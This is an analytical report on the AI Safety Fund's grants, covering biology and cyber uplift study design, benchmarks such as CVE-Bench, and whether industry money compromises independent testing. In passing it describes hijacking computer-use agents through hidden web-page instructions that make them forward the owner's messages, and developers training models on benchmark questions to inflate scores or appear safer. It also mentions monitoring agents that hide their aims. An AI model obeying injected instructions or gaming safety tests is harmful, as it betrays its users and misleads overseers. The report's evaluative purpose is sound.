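For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the trial's results came out, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The overall forecast of a 15 percentage point gain is well outside the trial's confidence interval, so low statistical power can't explain the error.

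The result only slightly lowered the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

### What about newer models?

The trial's results reflect models from mid-2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. Righetti wants a new trial every six months, but no laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models has been found. Hong and colleagues cite a few earlier hands-on studies that were short, had at most ten participants, or both. One of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab.

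The advice appears to have improved. In a comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model gets both right. Better advice could matter a good deal, since cloning was one of the two tasks that stopped most participants. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a benchmark that tests AI agents on 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. It doesn't test whether beginners would succeed with the agents' help.

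Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the result of repeating the trial with 2026 models. The median prediction was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A trial of the same size could not distinguish that from the 5.2 per cent in 2025. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 per cent. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also help, because more people would finish.

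## What did the cybersecurity and agent projects produce?

Seven of the 11 second-round grants went to projects on cybersecurity, AI agents or safeguards. By December 2026, no paper, dataset or report crediting the Fund had been found for any of the seven. It is too early to fault the grantees for this, since the Frontier Model Forum announced their grants only in December 2025 and the projects could run for a year. In August 2026, the latest news on the Forum's page about the Fund was still the announcement of the winners.

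The list of first-round grantees is missing, so no published result outside biology can be matched to a grant from that round.

Other teams have published work on most of the same questions, which gives some idea of what the seven projects could add.

### Security work with and without AI tools

Morgan State University, a public university in Baltimore, is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. It doesn't seem to have published its method. The word "operations" in the project's title suggests that the participants are defenders, since companies call the team that watches their networks a security operations centre.

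Much of that team's work is sorting large numbers of repetitive alerts, most of them harmless. *AI for Cyber Operations*, a project description from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also lists investigation, reporting and planning a response. Analysts also make decisions that depend on knowing their own organisation. A model might save hours on the alerts but be little use for these decisions, so a good study would score the two separately.

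*AI cybersecurity study*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a trial of language models in a working security operations centre. One of the agency's researchers calls it the first long-term industrial study of its kind. A trial like this shows what analysts use a model for on an ordinary day. It is less suited to measuring accuracy than an exercise in which researchers plant the attacks and can count the misses, because nobody in a live centre knows for certain how many attacks the team missed.

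Tech Show Frankfurt's *Press Releases* also advertises a commercial comparison of "AI-augmented" and "human-only" security performance. Its advice to executives is to use AI with human oversight. An independent university study would be better evidence than a seller's summary, even if it reached the same conclusion.

### How a cyber uplift study works

Researchers first decide who takes part, based on the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's danger threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it by materially helping a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. To test that, researchers would recruit students who have taken a security course, because professionals might need no help and complete beginners might fail however much they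 got. The researchers would then test the students' skill and randomly assign those at each skill level to groups.

The company's threshold counts only the help a model gives beyond what other public research and tools provide, so the choice of comparison group matters greatly. Meridian's call for proposals had suggested several groups, and comparing against each one measures something different.

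| Comparison group may use | What the AI group's lead over it would show |
|---|---|
| A web browser | What the model adds to public information |
| A browser and standard hacking software | What the model adds to the tools attackers already have |
| A browser and a human coach | How the model compares with a good teacher |

Keeping AI away from the comparison groups is harder than it was in 2024. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many programming tools have a model built in. If the researchers don't block these features, both groups in the comparison have AI.

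In a study of attackers, participants would try to break into a practice network with planted flaws. The researchers would record whether each person got into the first machine, gained an administrator's rights and reached the target, and how long each step took. Recording the steps matters because few participants may reach the target. In the laboratory trial of biology novices, only nine of 153 participants completed all the core tasks, which left very little to compare.

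Average finishing times can mislead. Suppose 10 of 20 people finish without AI, taking three hours on average. With AI, 10 similar people finish in two hours, and five weaker ones, who would have failed without it, finish in six. The AI group's average is 3.3 hours, so it looks slower even though AI helped everyone who finished. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of each group that has finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

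A study of defenders needs a different score, one that counts missed attacks and false alarms separately and records the time taken. If five alerts in 100 are real attacks, an analyst who dismisses all 100 is right 95 per cent of the time but misses every attack.

Computers can check many of these results, such as whether a participant copied a particular file. Written work needs human judges, who should not know which group produced it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, used this kind of blind judging in a randomised trial with three groups. The trial involved 527 red teams and 67 subject experts.

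A cyber study on the Fund's budget would have to be much smaller. If 30 per cent of people complete an exercise without AI and 50 per cent complete it with AI, a study needs about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An AI group and all three comparison groups would require 360 people, and the largest cybersecurity grant would provide less than $1,700 for each. A study with two groups and a good record of partial progress would be more realistic.

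### Attacks on industrial equipment

Nemesys Insights' grant is for an "ICS Benchmark and Human Uplift Study". The Frontier Model Forum doesn't spell out "ICS", but it almost certainly means industrial control systems, its standard meaning in cybersecurity.

Industrial systems suit an uplift study because attackers often seem to lack the knowledge to damage them. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about 40 attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. A handful reached the machinery, and how far they got depended on whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. If a model can supply that understanding, it removes the main obstacle to such attacks.

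AI systems already do well on puzzles in this field. Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's automated system solved 32 of 34 challenges in an industrial security competition and came sixth against human teams, although the company paused it after 24 hours. It reached 10,000 points in 5.4 hours, while the five best human teams, at their average pace, needed about 7.4 hours. These results are the developer's own account. Competition puzzles also have a definite solution, whereas someone attacking a real plant has to work out what the equipment does and what would damage it.

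Two benchmarks get closer to real equipment, though nothing links either to the Fund. *CritBench* (2026) tests language models in simulated digital substations, which are part of the electricity grid. *PLCBench* (2026) covers a later stage of an attack, when an AI agent already has access to a programmable logic controller, a small computer that operates equipment such as valves and motors. It tests whether the agent can cause lasting physical effects.

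Nemesys Insights could therefore be the third to produce a benchmark, but its uplift study would still be new. It also plans to run the benchmark and the study on the same subject. In biology, different teams ran the benchmarks and the laboratory trial, and it took a lot of investigation to explain why high scores did not lead to practical success. If Nemesys Insights gives its participants the same tasks as the models, it can check directly whether the benchmark predicts how much a model helps people.

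### Agents that operate a computer

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents with "computer interaction capabilities". *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as systems that use desktop programs, web pages and phone apps through a graphical interface, as a person would.

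The title could cover the risk of an agent attacking other people's systems or of an attacker taking over the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns about the second risk, because people now give agents control of whole computers, often including private files and email, and fraudsters can hijack those agents. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions for the agent to forward its owner's messages.

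Several benchmarks for these agents already exist. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites OS-Harm and RiOSWorld, which test how safely agents use a computer, and WAInjectBench, which tests methods for detecting hidden instructions. The Illinois project would need to test something these don't cover, perhaps attacks that are only possible when an agent can use a whole computer.

The university's closest published work, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), tested whether agents could exploit 40 real flaws in web applications. The new grant can't have paid for it, because it came out in March 2025, about nine months before the Forum announced the second-round grants. The Forum didn't name the Illinois researcher who won the grant, so the winner may belong to a different group.

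CVE-Bench is still a good example of the realistic test Meridian wanted. The researchers took flaws published in May and June 2024, all rated at least 9.0 out of 10 for severity. They rebuilt each vulnerable application in an isolated environment and made sure an attack on it worked, which took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. An agent succeeds if a program confirms that it has achieved any of eight goals, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding.

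Agents had to find each flaw themselves in the "zero-day" version of the test, while in the "one-day" version they also got the short public description that appears once a flaw is known. The best agents exploited five of the 40 flaws (13 per cent) when they had the description and five attempts at each. An agent designed for security competitions exploited only one under the same conditions.

### Groups of agents that punish each other

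The University of Toronto's project is about sanctioning, or punishment, in groups of language-model agents. Researchers often study this with a public goods game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses a version in which three agents repeatedly choose whether to contribute to a common pot or keep their money.

Suppose three agents have 10 coins each, and the game multiplies whatever they contribute by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three. If all three contribute their coins, each ends up with 15. If one keeps its coins, the free-rider ends up with 20 and the two contributors with 10 each. Each agent does better by free-riding, whatever the others do, but if all three free-ride, each ends up with 10.

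Suppose each contributor can pay one coin to take three from a free-rider. If both do, the free-rider ends up with 14 coins, less than the 15 it would have had by contributing. If only one does, the free-rider keeps 17 and is still better off than if it had contributed. Punishing leaves a contributor with nine coins, so each would rather the other did it. A study can measure whether language models pay to punish free-riders, and whether contributions rise when they do.

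The published paper closest to this subject is *Corrupted by Reasoning*. According to its subtitle, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, "become free-riders" in public goods games. The paper came out in June 2025, before the awards, and its acknowledgements list a separate grant from Schmidt Sciences, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, but not the Fund itself.

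Sanctions only work if agents can tell that someone has broken a rule. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that older systems had explicit rules, such as that an agent entering a park must pay a fee. Language-model agents often follow instructions in ordinary language, such as "be helpful", and two agents may disagree about whether a third has complied. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that violations are hard to detect when a monitor sees only part of what happens.

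That paper also tests whether AI-run firms collude in a simulated market, which points to a risk in the Toronto approach. Punishment can enforce bad rules as easily as good ones, so agents that fine free-riders in one setting might fine a firm for leaving a price-fixing cartel in another. More cooperation is therefore good only if the agents are cooperating on something that helps people outside the group.

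The Institute for Decentralized AI is also working on groups of agents. Its project appears to be about supervising large networks of them without a central overseer. Other funders still see a need for such work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announces a fund for research on agents that belong to different owners. The fund is about as large as the AI Safety Fund's original pool, and its partners include Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind.

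Apollo Research's project is about monitoring AI agents for signs that they are hiding their aims. FAR.AI's appears to be about how well language models' safeguards withstand attempts to defeat them.

### Do tests planned in 2024 still challenge current models?

Tests that ask an agent to exploit a single known type of flaw probably don't stay useful for long. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on agents that improve during an attack, collects published CVE-Bench results. In March 2025, when the Fund's evaluators were reading proposals, agents scored at most 13 per cent. In February 2026, two months after the Forum named the winners, OpenAI reported 90 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, which left the test little room to measure further improvement.

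The two scores are not fully comparable. OpenAI seems to have used only 34 of the 40 flaws, but even if its model had failed on the other six, it would have scored 76.5 per cent. A more serious problem is that GPT-5.3-Codex took the first version of the test, and a later audit found faults in its scoring. The developers have since fixed these faults and replaced one of the goals, uploading a file, with a harder one, running commands on the target's server. The revised test may be more difficult for current models, but the scoring faults are unlikely to account for most of the rise from 13 to 90 per cent.

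The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of software tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length grew more than fivefold between the January 2025 deadlines and the announcement of the winners that December, and would reach about 40 times its January 2025 level by the end of a one-year project starting in December. Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks may not grow at the same rate, but *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), citing the Institute's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that frontier models are particularly good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code.

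Longer exercises should remain useful as tests for longer. In a cyber range, a simulated network, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, so researchers can compare how far different models get even if none finishes. Industrial systems are harder still because the attacker must also understand physical equipment. If Nemesys Insights wrote its benchmark as a list of separate questions, it could lose its usefulness as the first CVE-Bench did, whereas a simulated plant with many stages would probably stay useful longer.

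In an uplift study, if an agent can complete the exercise by itself, a participant may only need to start it and wait. The study then measures participants' willingness to hand over the work and reveals little about their own skills. Researchers can check for this by adding a group of agents that work without people. If these agents do as well as the people with AI, the exercise is too easy for an uplift study, and it would be more useful to study which attacks still need a human.

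The Toronto project's tests are less likely to become too easy for newer models, because they study how agents behave rather than how much they can do. A more capable model won't necessarily punish free-riders more often or more fairly. The Illinois project could have the same advantage if it tests whether agents resist being hijacked. Both projects would have to repeat their tests on newer models, but they wouldn't need to design harder ones each time.

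## Could a fund paid for by AI companies support independent tests of their models?

A fund paid for by AI companies could support independent tests if the companies provided only the money and other people chose the projects, reviewed the results and decided what to publish. The AI Safety Fund partly followed this plan at first, with Meridian as an outside administrator. Since 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, has managed the money. There is no evidence that a company has influenced a grant or a result, but the Forum has published so little about how the Fund works that outsiders probably wouldn't see such influence if it existed.

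Company money biases a study only when someone picks an easy question, rejects an awkward proposal, softens a conclusion or holds back a paper. The best way to judge the arguments about the Fund is therefore to ask whether its rules made these actions harder, and what evidence would show that someone had taken them.

### What pooling protects against

A company that hires its own tester can drop the tester after a harsh report. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud while auditing Enron, which also paid it millions in consulting fees. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the testers, and suggest the Forum could start one by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They cite Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent,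 although Meridian had already announced that it was closing when their article appeared.

Pooling money reduces the power of any single company over testers. If four companies pay equal shares and one leaves over a damaging result, the fund loses a quarter of its income, whereas a tester who worked only for that company would lose all of theirs.

Pooling money from several companies does less to protect the independence of the tests when the companies all want the same result. A benchmark that ranks one company's model as the most dangerous hurts that company and may please the other three, while a finding that every leading chatbot helps beginners make weapons could bring stricter rules for all four. The best evidence of independence would be a project that embarrassed all the corporate funders and was still published in full.

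SecureBio's virology test is a partial example, since OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists who took it. Meserole's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* named the test as an achievement in December 2025. But a high score is also evidence of a model's scientific ability, so the companies had reasons to like the result. They would find it harder to welcome a study showing how easily users get around their safeguards.

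The four philanthropic donors could limit the companies' influence if they had a vote on grants, or if they had given enough for the Fund to operate without the companies' money. Neither is on record. Evidence from medicine suggests that adding other funders helps only somewhat. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 per cent of the trials funded by industry alone, and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. The difference may be because the other funders restrained the companies, or because the companies looked for partners mainly when a trial was likely to fail.

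An outside administrator can fund a critic without asking the companies first. In its funding calls, Meridian Prime promised that holding critical views of the funders would not disqualify an applicant, but evaluators could still count such views against one. To check whether Meridian kept the promise, outsiders would need to know which critics applied and how the evaluators scored them. Meridian was in financial trouble by 2025, which gave it a reason to keep its funders happy, though nothing suggests that it acted on this.

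### Who chooses the questions

The companies and donors decided what the Fund was for before Meridian gave out any money. In early 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described the Fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum, which focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Applicants could suggest their own topics, but only within the three fields of the open calls. A proposal to check whether the companies keep their own safety promises, for example, would not have fit.

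The fund's narrow purpose doesn't prove bias, because $10 million can pay for only so much research and the chosen risks are serious. The companies' influence would be a problem if they had vetoed topics that the reviewers wanted, or if good proposals on subjects uncomfortable for the companies were less likely to be funded than other good proposals. The Forum would have to release the scores of rejected proposals, at least in anonymous form, before anyone could check.

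The company experts on the advisory committee know which tests their employers already run, so they could stop the Fund from paying for the same work twice. But they might also see plans for a test of their employer's model and advise against it. Minutes that recorded who left the room for which discussion would help settle whether this happens, but neither Meridian nor the Forum has published any.

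During the transfer, the AI Safety Fund's home page said, according to an unofficial copy, that the Forum "brings unique value through its close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could match research spending to new safety priorities. The claim is plausible, because developers are the first to know which tests have become too easy for their newest models.

If the Fund's closeness to developers helps, we would expect developers to use the tests it pays for. OpenAI, which helps finance the Fund, and Reflection AI, which doesn't, have both reported results on the virology test. However, the grant for that test almost certainly dates from the round that Meridian ran, so the Fund could produce a useful test without the Forum in charge. Developers who can tell the Fund which work is needed can also discourage it from funding other work. The Fund would have a stronger case if it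 could point to a project it had funded against the companies' advice.

### The rule about deployed models

The Frontier Model Forum limited the first grants to research on deployed models, and Meridian kept a similar rule for later projects outside biosecurity.

The rule makes the results less useful in two ways. Companies decide whether a model is safe to release before outsiders can buy access to it, so a grantee who has to wait for the release can't inform that decision. The grantee also tests the model with its filters on, so a refusal shows that the safeguards work against that wording, but not what an attacker could learn by getting around them. The researchers in the laboratory trial with beginners and in SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 used models without the usual biological filters, which ordinary customers can't get.

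But the rule also makes grantees more independent. Anyone can pay for access to a deployed model, so a grantee doesn't have to ask the company for special access, and another team can repeat the test. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased model needs the company's permission, may have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and could lose access if the company dislikes the paper.

The Fund therefore gave up some information in exchange for independence from the companies. That was a reasonable choice for a first round, but it left the tests that matter most for a release decision to the companies and the testers they choose. Neither Meridian nor the Forum has explained the rule. The companies may have wanted to keep outsiders away from unreleased models, or Meridian may have wanted grantees who had no obligations to the companies.

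### Future grants, access and the Forum's board

Researchers may soften their findings without being asked, because they hope for another grant or early access to the next model. Koivula and Tlaie also warn about testers who own shares in an AI company or later take a job at one. Among other safeguards, they propose rotating testers, giving them a protected channel to report interference, and penalising companies that retaliate. Meridian did not mention a reporting channel in its calls.

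SecureBio has received two grants from the Fund and tested GPT-5.5 before its release, so it has a good deal to lose. It still reported weaknesses in the model's refusals. This is only weak evidence against self-censorship, because nobody outside SecureBio knows whether it left anything out. A better test would be to compare grantees' papers with similar papers by teams without the Fund's money, or to check whether teams with harsh findings were less likely to get a second grant. Too few results from the Fund are public to make either comparison yet.

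The 2025 transfer matters here because employees of AI companies govern the Frontier Model Forum. Its annual report lists six board members, one employee each from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs.

Even if the board leaves grants entirely to the Forum's staff, they work for an organisation that industry supports and company employees oversee. They therefore have more reason than Meridian's staff had to avoid a project that a member company would resent. The Forum could largely resolve this concern by stating whether the board votes on grants and whether a company can object to a project about its own model. A rule that kept the board out of individual awards would restore part of the separation that the Fund lost when Meridian closed.

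### What research on drug companies shows

The best evidence on industry funding comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The review was done for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

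Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 in 100 other studies had a favourable result, about 64 in 100 industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The review rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

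Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. On standard checks for bias, the industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for openness in medical research, reports that the reviewers pointed to how questions were framed and to selective reporting of favourable results. For instance, a company can compare its drug to a weak rival in an otherwise flawless trial. Checks on published studies also can't detect problems in studies that were never published.

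This pattern doesn't appear everywhere. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a study of abdominal and general surgery, counts 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgical fields. Five found a link between industry money and positive results, and six did not. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about sponsorship in basic science than in clinical trials, but calls the existing evidence "not reassuring".

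The AI Safety Fund differs from drug-company sponsorship in several ways. A drug company usually pays for a trial of its own product and wants the product to work, whereas the Fund pooled money from rival companies to look for dangers. Company staff also often take part in drug research (about four in five of the 409 highly cited trials had at least one author from industry), while the Fund's known grantees are outside organisations. It is also harder to tell which result an AI company would prefer, because a high score on a biology benchmark can worry a regulator but impress a customer.

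The Cochrane review's section on harms is the closest to AI safety testing, but its evidence is very weak. It comes from four papers, and the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. The medical research is a good reason to check how the Fund framed its questions and whether all its results were published, but it can't be used to estimate how biased those results are.

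### A pooled fund with stronger separation

The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, shows that an industry can help pay for research into the harm its own products do. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes how it began. A 1977 change to American clean air law required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other, and each produced science to defend its own position. In 1980 they founded the institute to do research that both could trust. The EPA contributes public money, including $25 million for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019).

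Greenbaum, who was then the institute's president, explains that the head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors have to agree on who sits on the board. The board then appoints two committees without the sponsors' approval. One chooses studies through open competition, and the other reviews every finished study and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the commentary with the results, whether positive or negative. Sponsors can influence the priorities in a five-year plan, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing the studies.

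The separation isn't complete. HigherGov, a website that compiles US government spending records, lists a further EPA grant of $15 million, awarded in September 2025. According to the grant's description, the board, which the sponsors agreed on, gives final approval for each study's funding. The sponsors therefore have some indirect influence, though much less than if their own employees sat on the board.

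The Health Effects Institute has also published findings that its industry sponsors might not like. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns, which supports rules that cost vehicle makers money. The same researchers found little benefit for newborns from local measures to reduce traffic congestion. This is the institute's own account of its work, but anyone can read the studies and the commentaries.

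In 1986 the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, also reviewed the institute's structure, internal controls and research quality. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* reports that the institute had completed four of its 49 projects six years after its founding. The AI Safety Fund's slow start is therefore not unusual for a new research funder, and does not by itself suggest that anyone was holding results back.

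The institute had an advantage over the Fund because a regulator paid part of the cost, had a say over the board and had strong reason to object if the research favoured vehicle makers. The Fund's philanthropic donors have no regulatory power and no known vote. The institute also studies pollutants that stay much the same for years, so its reviews can take longer than those of a funder of chatbot tests.

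The Forum could still use much of this structure to grant the money it has left. It could appoint outside researchers to choose the projects, ask different people to comment on the results, and promise to publish both the results and the comments. It wouldn't need large committees because it would have only a handful of grants to make.

### Criticism and the Forum's replies

Little published criticism deals with the Fund itself. Gizmodo, a technology news site, called the Fund's $10 million total "paltry" in October 2023 and noted that Amazon had recently invested $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo also doubted that many sceptics of AI would join the Forum's planned advisory board, and concluded that the Fund would let the companies carry on as before.

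The complaint about size is fair, but a fund's size doesn't determine whether it is independent. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million, so one company's payment could equal or exceed the Fund's entire original pool. Gizmodo wrongly expected the Fund to use the companies' own teams, whereas the Frontier Model Forum had announced grants for independent researchers. Gizmodo's doubts about the advisory board have held up better, since the Forum's documents about the Fund still don't name any members of an advisory body.

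The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms. Meserole's letter of December 2025 discussed the money allocated and the new tests, but not the Fund's independence or the loss of its outside administrator. The Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026 in a copy from September, contains no title on either subject. It does include an August 2025 technical report on third-party assessments, part of a series about the companies' safety frameworks. The Forum may have seen no need to answer so few critics.

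### Promises and disclosures

The table compares what the Fund's managers promised with what the Forum and the grantees had made public by September 2026. Some rows list no promise because the Fund never committed to disclosing those items.

| Item | Promise | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Results on the Fund's website | In April 2024, the Forum promised to put research outcomes there | No results section on the Forum's page about the Fund |
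| First-round names | Promised for July 2024 | Two of 12 in the Forum's later documents; a fuller list probably appeared in November 2024 |
| Second-round names | The Forum would announce the outcome | All 11 organisations and project titles, but no lead researchers |
| Amounts | None found | A total for each round, but no individual grants |
| Advisory committee | A mix of outside experts, company experts and grantmakers | No names |
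| Reviewers | None found | No names or number |
| Conflict-of-interest policy and grant agreement | Meridian linked to both in the calls | No readable copy |
| Final reports | None found, apart from the general promise of outcomes | None from the Forum; Nemesys Insights' team published three papers |
| Datasets | Open access preferred, with reasons for any limits | Virology test available to approved kinds of user; bacterial data still under review in December 2025 |

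The promise to publish outcomes is the clearest one that the Forum seems to have broken. In August 2026, more than two years after making it, the Forum still had no results section on its page about the Fund. The Fund's original website may have had one, but if so, the Forum should have moved it when it took over.

The missing items that matter most for judging independence are the full list of first-round grantees and the grant agreement. Without the list, nobody can check whether projects with awkward results went unreported, the kind of selective reporting that makes drug research unreliable. The agreement would show whether the Fund had a right to see or delay a paper. Individual grant amounts matter less, though they would show whether the Fund put most of its money into a few favoured groups.

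### Secrecy with and without a good reason

Some of the Fund's outputs should stay restricted, such as the bacterial benchmark's ordered list of attack tasks. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels for reporting on biological tests, one for the public, one for trusted experts and one for information that should stay private. Average scores and a description of the method usually belong at the public level, and the most dangerous prompts at one of the other two.

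None of this justifies withholding the name of a first-round grantee or the size of a grant. Knowing that a university received $300,000 doesn't help an attacker. The case for hiding who reviewed a particular proposal is stronger, because rejected applicants might put pressure on reviewers. But a funder can protect them by publishing one list of reviewers for the whole round. The Forum could fill most of the gaps in the table by publishing a single page with a row for each of the 23 grants.

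According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers working on AI and biology can get the virology dataset. Restricting access this way is sensible, since these groups have a use for the data and keeping it off the open web stops models from learning the answers by accident. But a journalist or an unaffiliated researcher may have no way to check a company's reported score, while the company's own safety team can get the questions. The company could train a model on them to raise its score, or train it to refuse them so that it looks safer. A regulator or university could guard against both by also testing models on questions that no developer had seen.

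A funder that controls the review of what is too dangerous to publish can delay an embarrassing paper and give a reason that outsiders can't check. The Forum reported in December 2025 that the bacterial benchmark's dataset and the software for using it were waiting for an information hazard review. It has not said who was carrying out the review, and its publications list includes no announcement that the data have been released. In the laboratory trial with beginners, the Forum had one seat on the ten-member board that authorised publication. For future projects, it could leave the decision to outside experts, set them a deadline, and publish their reasons for holding anything back.
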